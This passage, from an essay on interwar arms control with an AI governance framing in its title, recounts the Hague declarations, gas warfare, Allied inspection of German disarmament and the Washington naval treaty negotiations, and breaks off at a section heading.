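# Interwar attempts to restrict gas, warships and bombing, and what they imply for agreements on advanced AI

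## New weapons and the first attempts to ban them, 1899–1918

Between the two world wars, governments negotiated over several weapons that alarmed them: poison gas, the deliberate spread of disease, battleships bigger than any yet afloat, submarines, and bombers. Most of these were new and improving quickly, and a few barely existed. Anticipatory restraint here means an agreed limit that comes before a weapon is fully developed or widely deployed, and governments attempted it unusually often in the interwar years. Diplomats had already signed declarations at The Hague in 1899 against bombs dropped from balloons and shells filled with gas. Neither declaration kept its weapon out of the First World War, but later treaties adopted the wording of the one on gas.

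### Ways of restricting a weapon

Governments can restrict a weapon at several stages. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, distinguish agreements that block access to the underlying technology, forbid making the weapon, cap how many a state may have, or limit how armies may use it in war. A slightly coarser division is enough for the interwar period.

A use ban forbids using a weapon in war but leaves states free to develop and stockpile it. In an early example, the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, the signatories renounced small explosive bullets. A possession limit restricts what a state may build or keep in peacetime. The peace treaty of 1919, for example, allowed Germany no air force. A trade control restricts sales and transfers between countries. The victors of 1918 drew up an arms-traffic convention at Saint-Germain-en-Laye to do this, but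 it never came into force (Zanders, 2025, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*).

These kinds of rule differ in how easily a party can hide a violation. A gas attack soon becomes widely known because the soldiers who were gassed know what happened. A hidden factory is harder to find, so limits on possession raise the problem of verification, meaning any way for the parties to check on one another, from declarations to inspection.

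Possession limits also come in two forms. A quantitative limit caps the number or total amount of something, and a qualitative limit caps the size or power of each item. Russia proposed both at The Hague in 1899. The quantitative proposal would have frozen army numbers and military budgets for a fixed term. One of the qualitative proposals would have stopped every army from adopting a field gun better than the best already in service anywhere. *The Peace Conference at the Hague* (Holls, 1900), an account by the secretary of the American delegation, records that the field-gun proposal got no votes and that Russia itself abstained.

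Russia wanted a similar freeze on rifles that would forbid new types but allow improvements to existing ones. The delegates could not agree on how much improvement made a new type, a difficulty that would recur. They then voted separately on automatic rifles, which no army had yet adopted. Nine states favoured a ban, six opposed it and six abstained. Russia was the only great power to vote for it.

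### The declarations of 1899

Tsar Nicholas II called the conference, and twenty-six states attended. Historians still disagree about whether he feared the growing burden of modern war or wanted to halt an arms race Russia was losing. Hayashi, in *The Role and Importance of the Hague Conferences*, suspects there is some truth in both views. The conference set no limits on armies, budgets or guns, but it adopted three declarations on particular weapons, one each on expanding bullets, balloons and gas.

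The balloon declaration, reproduced by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) as *Declaration (IV,1)*, barred the parties for five years from throwing bombs or other missiles from balloons or by "other new methods of a similar nature". Its companion, ICRC, *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, committed the parties to abstain from using projectiles "the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases", and had no end date. Both declarations banned only the use of these weapons. They applied only in a war between parties, and stopped applying as soon as a state outside the agreement joined the fighting.

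The five-year term was an American amendment. Russia had asked for a permanent ban on bombing from the air. In the sub-committee, Captain William Crozier, the American army delegate, objected that nobody present had any experience of the weapon they were about to ban permanently. The sub-committee still voted for the permanent ban, so Crozier proposed a five-year limit to the full committee. He argued that the balloons of 1899 drifted with the wind and could not be aimed, so no country lost anything by giving them up. A steerable airship, however, might decide a battle by striking at a critical point, and if its crew could aim, the objection that bombs would hit bystanders would be much weaker. The Russian delegate pressed for a ten-year term but finally accepted five years to make the vote unanimous.

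The five-year term was short enough that nobody expected to lose a usable weapon. Royse (1928), in *Aerial Bombardment*, found that aeronautics was closer to success at the time than most of the civilian delegates supposed. An aluminium airship by the Austrian inventor David Schwartz had made headway against a strong wind in 1897 before it crashed. Count Zeppelin was building his first airship, and the American government had given the scientist Samuel Langley $50,000 towards an aeroplane that could carry a man. Royse also noted that Schwartz had built an earlier airship in St Petersburg, which failed while being inflated, and had then taken his work to Germany. On this reading, Russia was asking its rivals to forgo something it had tried and failed to make.

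Holls attributed the ban to "humanitarian reasons alone", but added a few lines later that the time limit "preserves liberty of action" as invention progressed. Royse concluded that humanitarian feeling had nothing to do with the ban, and drew the general rule that no state had ever voluntarily given up an effective weapon to its own disadvantage. Royse's conclusion looks right for the soldiers of the great powers, who shaped the final text, but it goes too far as an account of the whole conference. General den Beer Poortugael of the Netherlands attacked air bombing as a kind of treachery, because its victims could not guard against it, and foresaw gas being dropped from balloons onto troops. The small states also had self-interested reasons to support a ban, since a new weapon would cost them money and widen the gap between them and their large neighbours.

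Gas was an even more speculative weapon, since no army had used it, but this time the Americans took the uncertainty as a reason not to ban it. Their naval delegate, Captain Alfred Mahan, argued that an untried gas might prove decisive in a future war without causing needless suffering. The United States refused to sign the declaration, and Britain then refused too. According to Zanders, Britain's reason was that the American refusal left the declaration without a consensus.

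The conference had meanwhile banned "poison or poisoned weapons" in its general rules for war on land, without debate. Zanders argues that the delegates distinguished poison, which they saw as a natural substance and a disreputable old practice, from asphyxiating gases, which they saw as products of modern chemistry and industry. The rule on gas therefore depended on the narrower text, although the ban on poison might seem, at face value, to cover gas as well.

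Crozier objected that the proposed ban on expanding bullets was too narrow. It described how the forbidden bullet was made, and he warned of the "danger in attempting to cover a principle by the specification of details". He said designers would read the description and build something outside it that was just as cruel or worse, and he listed a few ways to do it. Only Britain had sided with him in committee. Britain and the United States both had an interest in the matter, since Britain was defending its own bullet and the Americans wanted to stay free to move to a smaller calibre.

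### The renewal of 1907

The balloon ban took effect in September 1900 and expired five years later, according to *Hague Declaration (IV,1)* on the Swedish legal database lagen.nu, so the second Hague conference, in 1907, had no ban in force to extend. The technology had also advanced by then. Royse points out that two great powers already had airships in their armed forces.

Belgium proposed renewing the ban on air bombing. Lord Reay, for Britain, said that land and sea gave armies enough room to fight and that the air should be left alone. *The Peace Convention*, an August 1907 press report in Papers Past, gives the committee vote as thirty in favour, five against and nine abstaining, with Germany's support conditional on everyone else agreeing. France and Russia were among the five against. Russia had earlier wanted a permanent ban, when it had no airships and little prospect of getting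 any.

The majority went ahead with the declaration. The official British text, FCDO (1910), extends the prohibition "to the close of the Third Peace Conference", which was expected within a few years. War broke out first and the third conference never met, so the declaration has no expiry date. Formally, it still binds its parties, which include Britain and the United States, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons* (1907) shows no signature by Germany, France, Russia, Italy or Japan. The same conference also reworded the existing rule against bombarding undefended towns to cover bombardment "by whatever means", including by aircraft. This change was less conspicuous but mattered to later lawyers.

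The gas declaration needed no renewal. Britain dropped its objection and joined on 30 August 1907 (FCDO, 1907). By 1914 the declaration covered all the main European powers, but the United States stayed out.

### What happened in the war

The renewed balloon ban had no legal effect on the First World War. It applied only between states that had joined it, and no two enemies in the war had both done so. German airships and aeroplanes bombed British and French towns, and Allied aircraft bombed German ones, without breaching the declaration.

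Gas is the more instructive case because the main belligerents had all agreed to the ban. The German army first tried using chemical shells, against the British and French near Neuve Chapelle in October 1914 and against the Russians at Bolimów in January 1915. According to 1914-1918-online's *Gas warfare*, the chemicals had no useful effect in either attack. The Neuve Chapelle shell also carried shrapnel, so spreading an irritant was arguably not its "sole object".

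On 22 April 1915, north of Ypres in Belgium, the Germans released gas from cylinders instead of firing it in shells. Specialist troops guided by the chemist Fritz Haber opened around 6,000 cylinders along seven kilometres of front, and the wind carried about 150 tonnes of chlorine to the Allied trenches, where the defenders had no masks. These figures come from The Trench's *After 99 years, back to chlorine*.

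Germany's legal defence relied on the wording of the declaration, which covered projectiles. It argued that gas released from steel cylinders in a trench broke no express term (HistoryNet). Within a month, on 18 May, a member of the House of Commons asked whether any convention forbade gas that did not come from a projectile. The minister, Harold Tennant, conceded the point about the text but answered that the signatories had "obviously" meant to prohibit the gas, not the means of spreading it (Hansard, 1915).

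Tennant had the stronger argument about the rule's purpose, and the Germans had a case on its wording. Crozier had described this gap between purpose and wording sixteen years earlier. The loophole helped Germany excuse the first attack, but bad drafting does not explain why the ban failed. Britain answered with its own gas cylinders at Loos that September, and both sides then moved to gas-filled artillery shells, the weapon the declaration named. If the text had read "gas" instead of "projectiles", Germany would have needed a different excuse in April 1915, but nothing in either side's conduct over the next three years suggests that it would have held back. The declaration had in any case lapsed under its own terms by the time the United States, which was not a party to it, entered the war in 1917.

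### Where each weapon stood in 1918

The interwar limits were anticipatory to different degrees, because some of these weapons had already done much more than others by the armistice of November 1918.

The Trench describes the release of gas as a daily occurrence from the first chlorine attack to the last day of the war, and Jones (2015), in *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War*, cites an estimate of half a million victims. A later ban on gas was therefore hardly anticipatory, since armies had already developed the weapon, used it widely and learned to protect themselves from it. But no one had yet dropped gas from aircraft on a city, which was the use the public feared in the 1920s, and a ban did anticipate that use.

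German agents had carried out scattered sabotage operations with cultivated bacteria, mostly against horses and other livestock. Few people knew of these operations at the time, although the press widely covered the discovery of a set of vials in the German legation in Bucharest. No army had used disease as a battlefield weapon in any organised way, so the limit on germ warfare was the most anticipatory of the interwar limits.

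Air raids in the First World War killed about 1,400 people in Britain, between 700 and 800 in Germany and several hundred in France, a small number beside the millions of soldiers who died. But in the worst raid on London, in June 1917, about twenty aircraft killed 162 people, and it was easy to imagine what larger fleets could do. Ten years later, Royse called the wartime aircraft primitive compared with the bombers that had replaced them, and expected attacks on civilian morale in the next war. Limits on bombing would therefore apply to a weapon that had already killed civilians, but whose full strength people could still only forecast.

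Only some of the warships of this period were new kinds of weapon. Capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that carried the heaviest guns, had been the measure of naval power for decades, and only their size was new. Most of the next generation had yet to be built. Congress had authorised ten battleships and six battlecruisers in 1916, but American yards had hardly begun on them when the war ended. Japan had large plans of its own. A cap on the size of such ships would restrain vessels that did not yet exist, but of a type navies already understood. Aircraft carriers were still experimental. Britain's *Argus*, the first with a full-length flight deck, entered service in September 1918, too late to fight in the war.

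The submarine fits worst of all. Custom required a warship to stop a merchant vessel and see to the safety of its crew before sinking it. German submarines sank merchant ships around the British Isles without warning for part of 1915 and again from February 1917. Over the whole war they destroyed several thousand merchant ships. Captain J. O. Fisher of the United States Navy, introducing Royse's book, recalled that submarines had come near to depriving Britain of command of the sea, and that Britain had since become keen to outlaw them.

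### The League of Nations

Some of the later negotiations took place within the League of Nations, whose Covenant was part of the peace treaties of 1919 and 1920. The League was to settle disputes by arbitration, protect its members collectively against attack and reduce national armaments to the lowest safe level. It began work in January 1920 with three main bodies. The Council was small and gave permanent seats to the great powers that had joined. In the Assembly, every member had one vote and could raise any urgent matter, which gave small states a platform they had lacked. A permanent Secretariat, later based in Geneva, did the paperwork. Important decisions generally had to be unanimous.

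The League had no authority over the states whose weapons mattered most. The American Senate refused to ratify the Treaty of Versailles, so the United States never joined. Germany joined only in 1926 and the Soviet Union in 1934. The League's leading members also disagreed about its purpose. France would not disarm without an international force and international oversight of arms production, both of which Britain and the United States had rejected during the drafting of the Covenant.

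## Germany disarmed under inspection, 1919–1927

The first postwar limits on possessing weapons applied only to the defeated states. In Part V of the Treaty of Versailles, signed in June 1919, the victors fixed the size and equipment of Germany's armed forces and gave Allied officers the right to enter the country and check compliance. Austria, Hungary and Bulgaria received similar terms. The great powers never accepted foreign inspectors in this period, so Germany offers the best evidence of what inspection could do with the methods of the time.

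### The arms clauses

The land clauses, reproduced in Harvard Law School Library's *Part V. Military, Naval and Air Clauses* (1919), cut the army to 100,000 men and dissolved the General Staff, the body that planned Germany's wars (Article 160). Article 173 abolished conscription, and Article 174 made each soldier enlist for twelve years so that the army could not build a reserve by giving many men short training. Under Article 168, only Allied-approved factories could make arms, and all other arms factories had to close within three months.

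Article 171 banned the manufacture and import of tanks, armoured cars and poison gas. The general ban on gas later borrowed its wording from the article's phrase about gases, as The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol* recounts. Germany had built only about twenty tanks during the war, so the tank ban stopped an industry that had barely started.

The naval clauses, in the U.S. State Department's *Section II.—Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)*, left Germany six old battleships, six light cruisers, twelve destroyers and twelve torpedo boats. Replacement battleships could not displace more than 10,000 tons (Article 190). Article 191 banned submarines, "even for commercial purposes", and Article 198 banned any military or naval air force.

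The treaty put no limit on military spending, though Marshal Foch, the French commander of the Allied armies, had wanted one in January 1919. According to *From Versailles to Baghdad* (Tanner, 1992), Germany used this gap to invest heavily in military research.

### The inspectors at work

Articles 203 to 210 created separate commissions for the army, the navy and the air force (U.S. State Department, *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)*). The Inter-Allied Military Control Commission was the largest and lasted the longest. Its members could go "as often as they think desirable" to "any point whatever in German territory". Germany had to give them any document they needed and pay their costs.

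The German government carried out the destruction, and the inspectors checked it. *Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968) points out that the French word *contrôle* means inspection or auditing, which describes the job better than the English "control". An inspector who found a hidden store could only report it. The complaint then went up through a committee under Foch and a conference of Allied ambassadors in Paris, and if necessary to the heads of government.

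France, Britain, Italy, Belgium and Japan supplied the officers. The United States had stayed out of the treaty and sent none, so French officers took the American places. General Charles Nollet of France led 337 officers and about 700 other ranks. France held four of the nine votes until 1923, when the ambassadors required unanimity, which gave Britain a veto.

Tanner counts 33,381 inspections in thirty-nine and a half months of active work, or about twenty-eight a day. By May 1922, according to *New York Times* figures that Tanner cites, Germany had destroyed 5.9 million rifles and carbines, 104,000 machine guns, 35.7 million loaded shells and mines, and 13,383 aeroplanes.

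Nobody knew what share of the total this was, because the Allies never obtained a reliable count of what Germany had started with. They argued about it for years, among themselves and with the Germans. The treaty came into force only in January 1920, more than six months after signature, and until then the German army demobilised unobserved apart from a few trial visits. Hundreds of thousands of weapons passed to civilians, and former soldiers formed armed leagues. Germany also claimed to have destroyed large stocks before the inspectors arrived.

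The treaty also left "war material" undefined. General J. H. Morgan, a British member of the commission, asked whether a field kitchen or a motor lorry counted, and how anyone could tell a military explosive from a commercial one. Nitrogen compounds went into fertiliser as well as gunpowder. General Francis Bingham, who headed the armaments branch, said factories made sporting and military rifles on practically the same machinery. Inspectors had to settle these dual-use questions case by case.

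German obstruction was mostly petty. Burns and Urquidi describe German liaison officers who failed to turn up, or who disappeared during a visit, giving the officer in charge of the site an excuse to refuse entry. Others postponed inspections, saying a crowd might attack the visitors. In January 1921 the naval commission complained that such tactics had left the destruction of war material "almost at a standstill". Germans also concealed arms on a larger scale. At one plant in Saxony the inspectors found 600 barrels for 105-millimetre guns, behind secret walls according to TribLive's *What arms inspections wrought*. The commission began paying informers up to 2.5 per cent of the value of whatever they helped to find, with money advanced by the German government. Violence was rare. Crowds stoned Allied vehicles at Ingolstadt and Passau in the autumn of 1922, but Bingham treated these as exceptions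 and said the work had gone smoothly overall.

### Enforcement and withdrawal

Germany missed most of the original deadlines. The British and Italian governments blamed the disorder of the early republic and wanted to negotiate, while the French and Belgians suspected bad faith and wanted to occupy more German territory. At the end of 1920, Foch's committee reported that Germany had still not closed its surplus military schools, disclosed how it made its explosives or finished destroying its surplus weapons. In May 1921 the Allies jointly threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial district, over disarmament and unpaid reparations. By August the committee could report that Germany had completed all three tasks.

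In January 1923 France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr over reparations alone, and Britain did not take part. Germany responded with passive resistance and refused to deal with French or Belgian inspectors, and inspection all but stopped for nearly two years. The disputed occupation halted disarmament, which an earlier joint threat had sped up.

The commission resumed work with a general inspection from September 1924 to January 1925. Tanner reports that Germany had complied with 95 per cent of the terms, but the remaining violations included serious ones. The army had revived the General Staff under another name and was training short-term recruits, and many arms factories had still not converted to civilian work. Allied troops were due to leave the northern zone of the occupied Rhineland, around Cologne, on 10 January 1925, but they stayed, and in June the Allies gave Germany a list of thirteen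 violations.

In the Locarno agreements of late 1925, Germany accepted its western borders, and the Allies began to treat it as a partner. The arms firm Krupp finally started demolishing its big gun plants in October 1925. The Allies left the Cologne zone by the end of January 1926, although several complaints were unresolved, and Germany joined the League of Nations that September.

In December 1926 German Social Democrats told the *Manchester Guardian* that the army had been producing aircraft, bombs and poison gas in the Soviet Union. The Soviet government confirmed this. The Allies took no action and dissolved the commission on schedule, on 31 January 1927. Morgan later wrote that the Allies had withdrawn it, despite known violations, in return for Locarno. Under Article 213 the League's Council could still order an investigation by majority vote, but it never did.

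### Evasion abroad and at home

The inspectors had no right of entry outside Germany, and the armed forces moved some of their most sensitive work abroad. In 1922 the navy began to subsidise a submarine design office in The Hague, the Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw, to keep its technical knowledge current while Germany had no submarines. Burns and Urquidi doubt that this broke the treaty, since a private firm did the work abroad. Tanner adds that submarine crews trained in the Netherlands, Spain and Finland.

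Cooperation with the Soviet Union went further. The Soviets wanted military technology, and the German army wanted somewhere to test weapons and train with them. On 15 March 1922 the army signed a preliminary contract with the aircraft company Junkers to build aeroplanes there. The two countries later set up three joint sites: an airfield at Lipetsk for training pilots, a tank centre at Kazan and a gas-testing ground near Saratov. Tanner dates the arrangements for all three before the Treaty of Rapallo, which restored relations between the two countries in April 1922. Burns and Urquidi found little beyond administrative groundwork before 1923, and their later dating is more plausible. The Lipetsk school opened in 1925, and the tank school began its courses in 1929. All three sites had closed by the end of 1933.

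General Hans von Seeckt, the army's commander, wrote in September 1922 that even official knowledge on the government's part "must be entirely excluded", but leading ministers in every cabinet knew roughly what the army was doing.

Civil aviation gave Germany a military reserve, because airliner factories could switch to bombers and airline pilots were already trained to fly. The permanent ban covered only military aviation. In 1920 the aeronautical commission found that four factories had built or were building 57 civil aircraft without permission. A smaller Committee of Guarantee took over in May 1922, but it needed German consent for most of its visits. The UK Parliament's *Protocol constituting an Agreement for the application of Article 198* (1926) records a new agreement on air control that Germany and five Allied governments signed in May 1926. The committee closed that August. The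 agreement barred the use of civil aircraft in military training. Foch's staff later read in a German newspaper that seaplanes had joined the naval manoeuvres of September 1928. Foch argued that Germany was in breach either way, because naval seaplanes would violate the treaty and civilian ones would violate the agreement. The British refused to sign a protest.

British intelligence gives some idea of the scale of evasion inside Germany. In January 1930 General Milne, the head of the British army, reported eight kinds of violation. The German army had trained about 7,000 men beyond the legal limit in 1929. It was exercising with tractors in place of light tanks and dummies in place of forbidden guns, and a Swedish firm was making three-man armoured vehicles for it.

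### The pocket battleship

The navy's best-known answer to the treaty was mostly legal. Article 190 limited only a battleship's displacement, to 10,000 tons, and Tanner notes that the treaty did not limit the calibre of its guns. Battleships of the 1920s commonly displaced around 30,000 tons, so the limit had seemed to leave Germany a choice between a slow coast-defence vessel and an ordinary cruiser.

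The *Deutschland*, launched in 1931, was built under a weight limit, so every ton saved on the hull was available for guns, armour or engines. To save weight, German designers welded the hull electrically instead of riveting it. They chose diesel engines, which gave the ship a very long range. It carried six 11-inch guns, while foreign cruisers of about the same official tonnage carried 8-inch guns. Nearly all the battleships that could outgun it were too slow to catch it. Journalists called it and its two successors "pocket battleships".

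The State Department's notes describe the ship's striking power as comparable to a battleship's. That is fair for its guns, but its armour was closer to a cruiser's. The finished ship also exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by several hundred tons, so cheating accounts for a little of its power. Most of the advantage, though, came from the difficulty Captain Crozier had raised about bullets in 1899. The drafters had limited only the ship's tonnage, so the designers worked on its other properties. The British government worried about the new techniques but did not try to stop them.

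### Whether inspection failed

The argument that inspection failed relies mainly on the army's persistence. John Wheeler-Bennett, a British historian of the German army, wrote in 1954 that Seeckt had got round the disarmament clauses with "staggering success". *The Versailles Treaty* (1919), from German History in Documents and Images, likewise describes an army that broke the terms from the outset by hiding weapons and arming and training an illegal reserve, the "black Reichswehr".

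After reviewing research on captured German documents, Burns and Urquidi instead concluded that the inspectors had missed many details but no important violation, and that the evasions up to 1932 had added little to Germany's military strength. They admitted that this evidence has a weakness, since people who violate treaties may not leave a record of it. Their conclusion also fits badly with their own finding that the Allies did not know about Germany's early arrangements with the Soviets, and it is much stronger for what happened inside Germany.

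Tanner agrees about the numbers. Even if Germany had mobilised every illegally trained man, its army would have been smaller than France's active forces alone, and it had no heavy weapons. Tanner takes the secret research and testing more seriously, because they kept German industry from falling behind in the design of aircraft, warships, armoured vehicles and gas.

Shuster (2006), in *German Disarmament After World War I*, concludes that one of the main lessons of the inspections is that Allied policy was effective when it was united and backed by sanctions. The sequence of events supports this. Germany acted fastest after the joint ultimatum of 1921, and the Allies gave up their inspectors while they still had unanswered complaints and fresh evidence from the Soviet Union. They continued to learn about German activities afterwards. Burns and Urquidi judged that ordinary intelligence had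 been as reliable as the commission at uncovering violations, and Milne's report shows how much the British government knew in 1930. The commission largely succeeded in dealing with stocks and factories, and the later failure lay with governments that had the information and chose not to act on it. But inspectors could not remove German engineers' knowledge, which the engineers kept up to date by working abroad.

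### A limit imposed on one side

Germany had no part in negotiating these terms. In 1919 its delegation offered to accept the main ideas, including the end of conscription, if other states did the same "within two years at most" and Germany could join the League at once, according to the U.S. State Department's *Chapter I.—Effectives and cadres of the German Army (Art. 159 to 163)*. It also wanted no foreign supervision. The Allies refused these conditions, although the preamble to Part V presented German disarmament as a step towards "a general limitation of the armaments of all nations".

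That general limitation never came. Burns and Urquidi think its absence gave Germany a strong moral argument, which prepared British and American opinion to accept the end of the disarmament clauses. Tanner goes further, arguing that resentment of the foreign officers and their unannounced visits eventually harmed the Allies more than disarmament had helped them. Hitler brought back conscription in March 1935, and three months later Britain accepted a larger German fleet in a separate naval agreement.

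Germany's case is therefore weak evidence of how often a state would cheat on a limit it had negotiated. The German army wanted to escape the treaty from the start, whereas a government that has negotiated a limit usually has some interest in keeping its rivals bound by it. A negotiated limit would probably also have had much weaker inspection. Allied officers got into German factories because Germany had lost the war, and most governments of the time thought such visits incompatible with sovereignty.

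The practical difficulties depended much less on Germany's consent. Under any treaty, inspectors would have struggled to verify reductions without a starting inventory, to classify machinery that made both sporting and military rifles, or to keep track of engineers who moved to The Hague. A tonnage limit would also encourage shipbuilders to make lighter hulls, whether their government had negotiated the limit or had it imposed.

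## The Washington treaty on warships, 1921–1922

While Allied inspectors were still at work in Germany, the strongest naval powers negotiated limits on their own fleets. Delegates from the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy met in Washington on 12 November 1921, and on 6 February 1922 they signed what historians usually call the Five-Power Treaty. The treaty limited possession of warships, but gave no party the right to inspect another's shipyards. It most affected capital ships that were unfinished or not yet begun.

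### Why the three largest navies wanted a limit

When the conference opened, the American navy had completed one of the sixteen capital ships in its 1916 programme and spent over $330 million on the other fifteen, according to *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921). Japan was working towards an "eight-eight" fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) notes that every ship in the fleet was to be less than eight years old, so Japan would have had to finish about two new capital ships a year just to keep it that new. Britain still had the most ships, but only one of the new size, the 41,200-ton battlecruiser *Hood*, and had ordered four larger ones.

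All three governments were under pressure to save money. British output fell by 9.7 per cent in 1921 (Maurer and Maurer, 2023, *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*), and the newspaper owners Lord Northcliffe and Lord Rothermere campaigned against spending on warships. Japan's prime minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, told parliament that the conference would let Japan cut military spending and keep "a little surplus for the future". The naval commentary *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922, Teaching American History) suggested that less competition might save Japan from ruin, or from going to war early to justify what it had spent.

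In the United States the pressure came from the Senate, where William Borah of Idaho tried to stop battleship building by cutting the navy's money and introduced a resolution telling President Warren Harding to call a conference. A history published by the U.S. Naval Institute says Harding resisted until popular support for disarmament grew too strong. It adds that the war had raised doubts about battleships because submarines had done far more damage than the battle fleets. The airman Billy Mitchell was also insisting that bombs could sink any ship.

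British and Japanese leaders also feared losing a naval race. Austen Chamberlain, the British finance minister, thought the United States would outbuild Britain. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, said of competing with the Americans that "it is a foregone conclusion that we are simply not up to it". Harding meant to use this fear. He privately told a journalist that he would talk sweetly at first, but that if the others refused a deal, the United States would join the race in earnest.

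Maurer and Maurer think this prospect did much to produce the agreement. But Michael Krepon argues in *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012) that neither Congress nor the public would have supported a vigorous build-up. If Krepon is right, Harding was partly bluffing, and the bluff worked because foreign governments looked at what the United States could afford and could not be sure what Congress would vote for.

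### Hughes's offer and the final result

On the first day, after President Harding's speech of welcome, his secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed a ten-year halt to building capital ships and read out which ships each navy should scrap. The delegates had expected only speeches of welcome. The Associated Press's *Hughes Thrills Arms Delegates* (1921) called the plan more drastic than "the most ardent advocate of disarmament dared hope". Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, who had helped plan the conference, had not believed that either Britain or Japan would accept it.

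Hughes argued that governments could not regulate a building race while it continued, because each programme provoked another, so they had to stop at their existing strength. He measured that strength by the tonnage of each navy's capital ships, including the work already done on unfinished ones. Limits on smaller warships would be set in proportion to that tonnage.

The United States would scrap its fifteen unfinished ships and fifteen old ones. Britain would give up four new battlecruisers it had not started and nineteen older ships. Japan would abandon eight ships it had not started and scrap seven new ones and ten old ones. Newspapers reported a total of 66 ships, which matches these lists only if one leaves out the twelve ships not yet started. That number is still associated with the treaty, although the final lists were different.

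Krepon compares the offer with the outcome, using Burns and Urquidi's figures. The Spectator (1921) gives the ceilings Hughes first proposed for each fleet.

| Capital ships, in tons | United States | Britain | Japan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To be scrapped or cancelled, Hughes's offer | 846,000 | 583,000 | 449,000 | 1,878,000 |
| Scrapped or cancelled, final treaty | 771,000 | 591,000 | 415,000 | 1,777,000 |
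| Long-term ceiling, Hughes's offer | 500,000 | 500,000 | 300,000 | 1,300,000 |
| Long-term ceiling, final treaty | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 1,365,000 |

Three months of bargaining changed the capital-ship totals by only about 5 per cent, mostly because of a dispute over a single Japanese battleship. Hughes had also proposed limiting the United States and Britain to 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers and 90,000 tons of submarines each, and Japan to 270,000 and 54,000 tons, but the final treaty contained none of these totals.

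### Sixty per cent or seventy

Katō accepted the plan in principle and said that Japan had never claimed a navy equal to the British or American one. But his naval staff wanted 70 per cent of American strength, and Hughes had offered 60. Japan's defence plan of 1907 had already called for 70 per cent, according to a book review from The Japan Society.

Japanese planners believed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific would need about one and a half times the defender's strength. By that rule, Japan would be safe with more than two-thirds of the American fleet's strength. At 70 per cent, Japan would face a fleet 1.43 times the size of its own (1 ÷ 0.7), just under the threshold, but at 60 per cent it would face one 1.67 times the size (1 ÷ 0.6), well above it. Under the final ceilings, the difference between 60 and 70 per cent was 52,500 tons, equal to one and a half of the largest battleships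 the treaty allowed. American planners expected their own fleet to have to cross the ocean, and they insisted on 60 per cent as firmly as the Japanese resisted it.

Hughes made his case in a November telegram, the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*. He said he had taken the fleets as they stood rather than choosing a ratio for Japan. By his count, which credited unfinished ships for the work done on them, Japan had nearer 50 per cent than 60, so he considered the offer generous. He argued that a ratio drawn from "general assumptions of national needs" would restart the competition. This was a strong argument for basing the ratio on some existing fact, since any government could claim a need. It was a weaker argument for using the existing fleets, because the result depended on the date of the count and on the credit given for half-built ships,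 of which the United States had by far the most.

Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation*, a State Department record from 1936, quotes the minutes of a private meeting on 2 December 1921, where Katō said he still thought Japan deserved 70 per cent but did not want to argue on technical grounds. His difficulty was justifying 60 per cent to the Japanese public. He said news of American fortifications on Pacific islands always caused alarm in Japan, and it would help if the United States agreed not to strengthen Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii. Japan would leave Formosa (now Taiwan) and some other islands as they were.

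This proposal affected the planners' calculation because an American fleet without repair yards and fuel stores in the western Pacific would arrive weaker than it had set out. Losing only a tenth of its fighting strength on the way would reduce its advantage from 1.67 to 1.5. The freeze could therefore give Japan roughly the security it had sought from the extra ships, without changing the ratio Hughes wanted.

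Hughes first proposed that either country could fortify its islands after giving notice, and that the other could then leave the naval treaty. He eventually accepted a freeze on fortifications that excluded Hawaii, as part of a wider Pacific settlement. Britain and Japan replaced their alliance, which the Americans distrusted, with a four-power pact that also included the United States and France. A nine-power treaty dealt with China.

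The United States gave up less in the freeze than it appeared to. In the 1936 discussion that Pell recorded, Admiral William Standley said the country had held the Philippines for 38 years without fortifying them, and General Stanley Embick said the army considered them indefensible. The historian Arthur Tiedemann, whom Krepon quotes, concluded that the treaty secured the home territories of both countries but left Japan in unchallengeable control of East Asian waters. American officers who planned to relieve the Philippines disliked the treaty for that reason. Japanese officers who wanted 70 per cent also disliked it, and Katō's own naval adviser, Vice Admiral Katō Kanji, declared that war with America had begun that day.

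### The battleship *Mutsu*

Hughes's list left each of the three navies with one battleship or battlecruiser completed to late-war standards: *Hood*, the American *Maryland* and the Japanese *Nagato*. It included *Nagato*'s sister ship, *Mutsu*, among the unfinished ships, but the Japanese replied that *Mutsu* was already in commission. Schoolchildren had given money towards building it, according to Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), and Katō told Hughes that he could hardly justify scrapping it.

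If Japan kept *Mutsu*, it would have two of the most modern ships to America's one. The treaty therefore let the United States finish two sister ships of *Maryland* in exchange for scrapping two older battleships. Britain had no comparable ship under construction, so the treaty let it build two new ones, after which it had to scrap four old ones. Japan scrapped the older *Settsu*. Although the treaty was meant to stop new construction, saving *Mutsu* put four more battleships into service in the American and British navies.

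### Reading the Japanese cables

Hughes knew more about Japan's position than Katō realised. The Cipher Bureau, a secret office in New York run by the former code clerk Herbert Yardley, had broken the Japanese delegation's cipher. The U.S. Army puts the bureau's output at nearly 5,000 messages over a few months. The cables showed that Tokyo would settle for less than its delegates were demanding, and NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021) says this helped American negotiators press Japan down to the minimum it would accept.

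The NSA also calls the material mixed. Some translations came late and repeated what newspapers had already printed, although they were useful for confirming which reports were true. Japan's foreign minister, Uchida Yasuya, did not keep his government's position secret either. In December 1921, *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State* reported that Uchida was prepared to yield on the ratio as part of a general agreement that included fortifications. Codebreaking probably made Hughes more confident in refusing 65 or 70 per cent, but he still had to accept the freeze on fortifications and let Japan keep *Mutsu* to get 60.

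### What the parties could build

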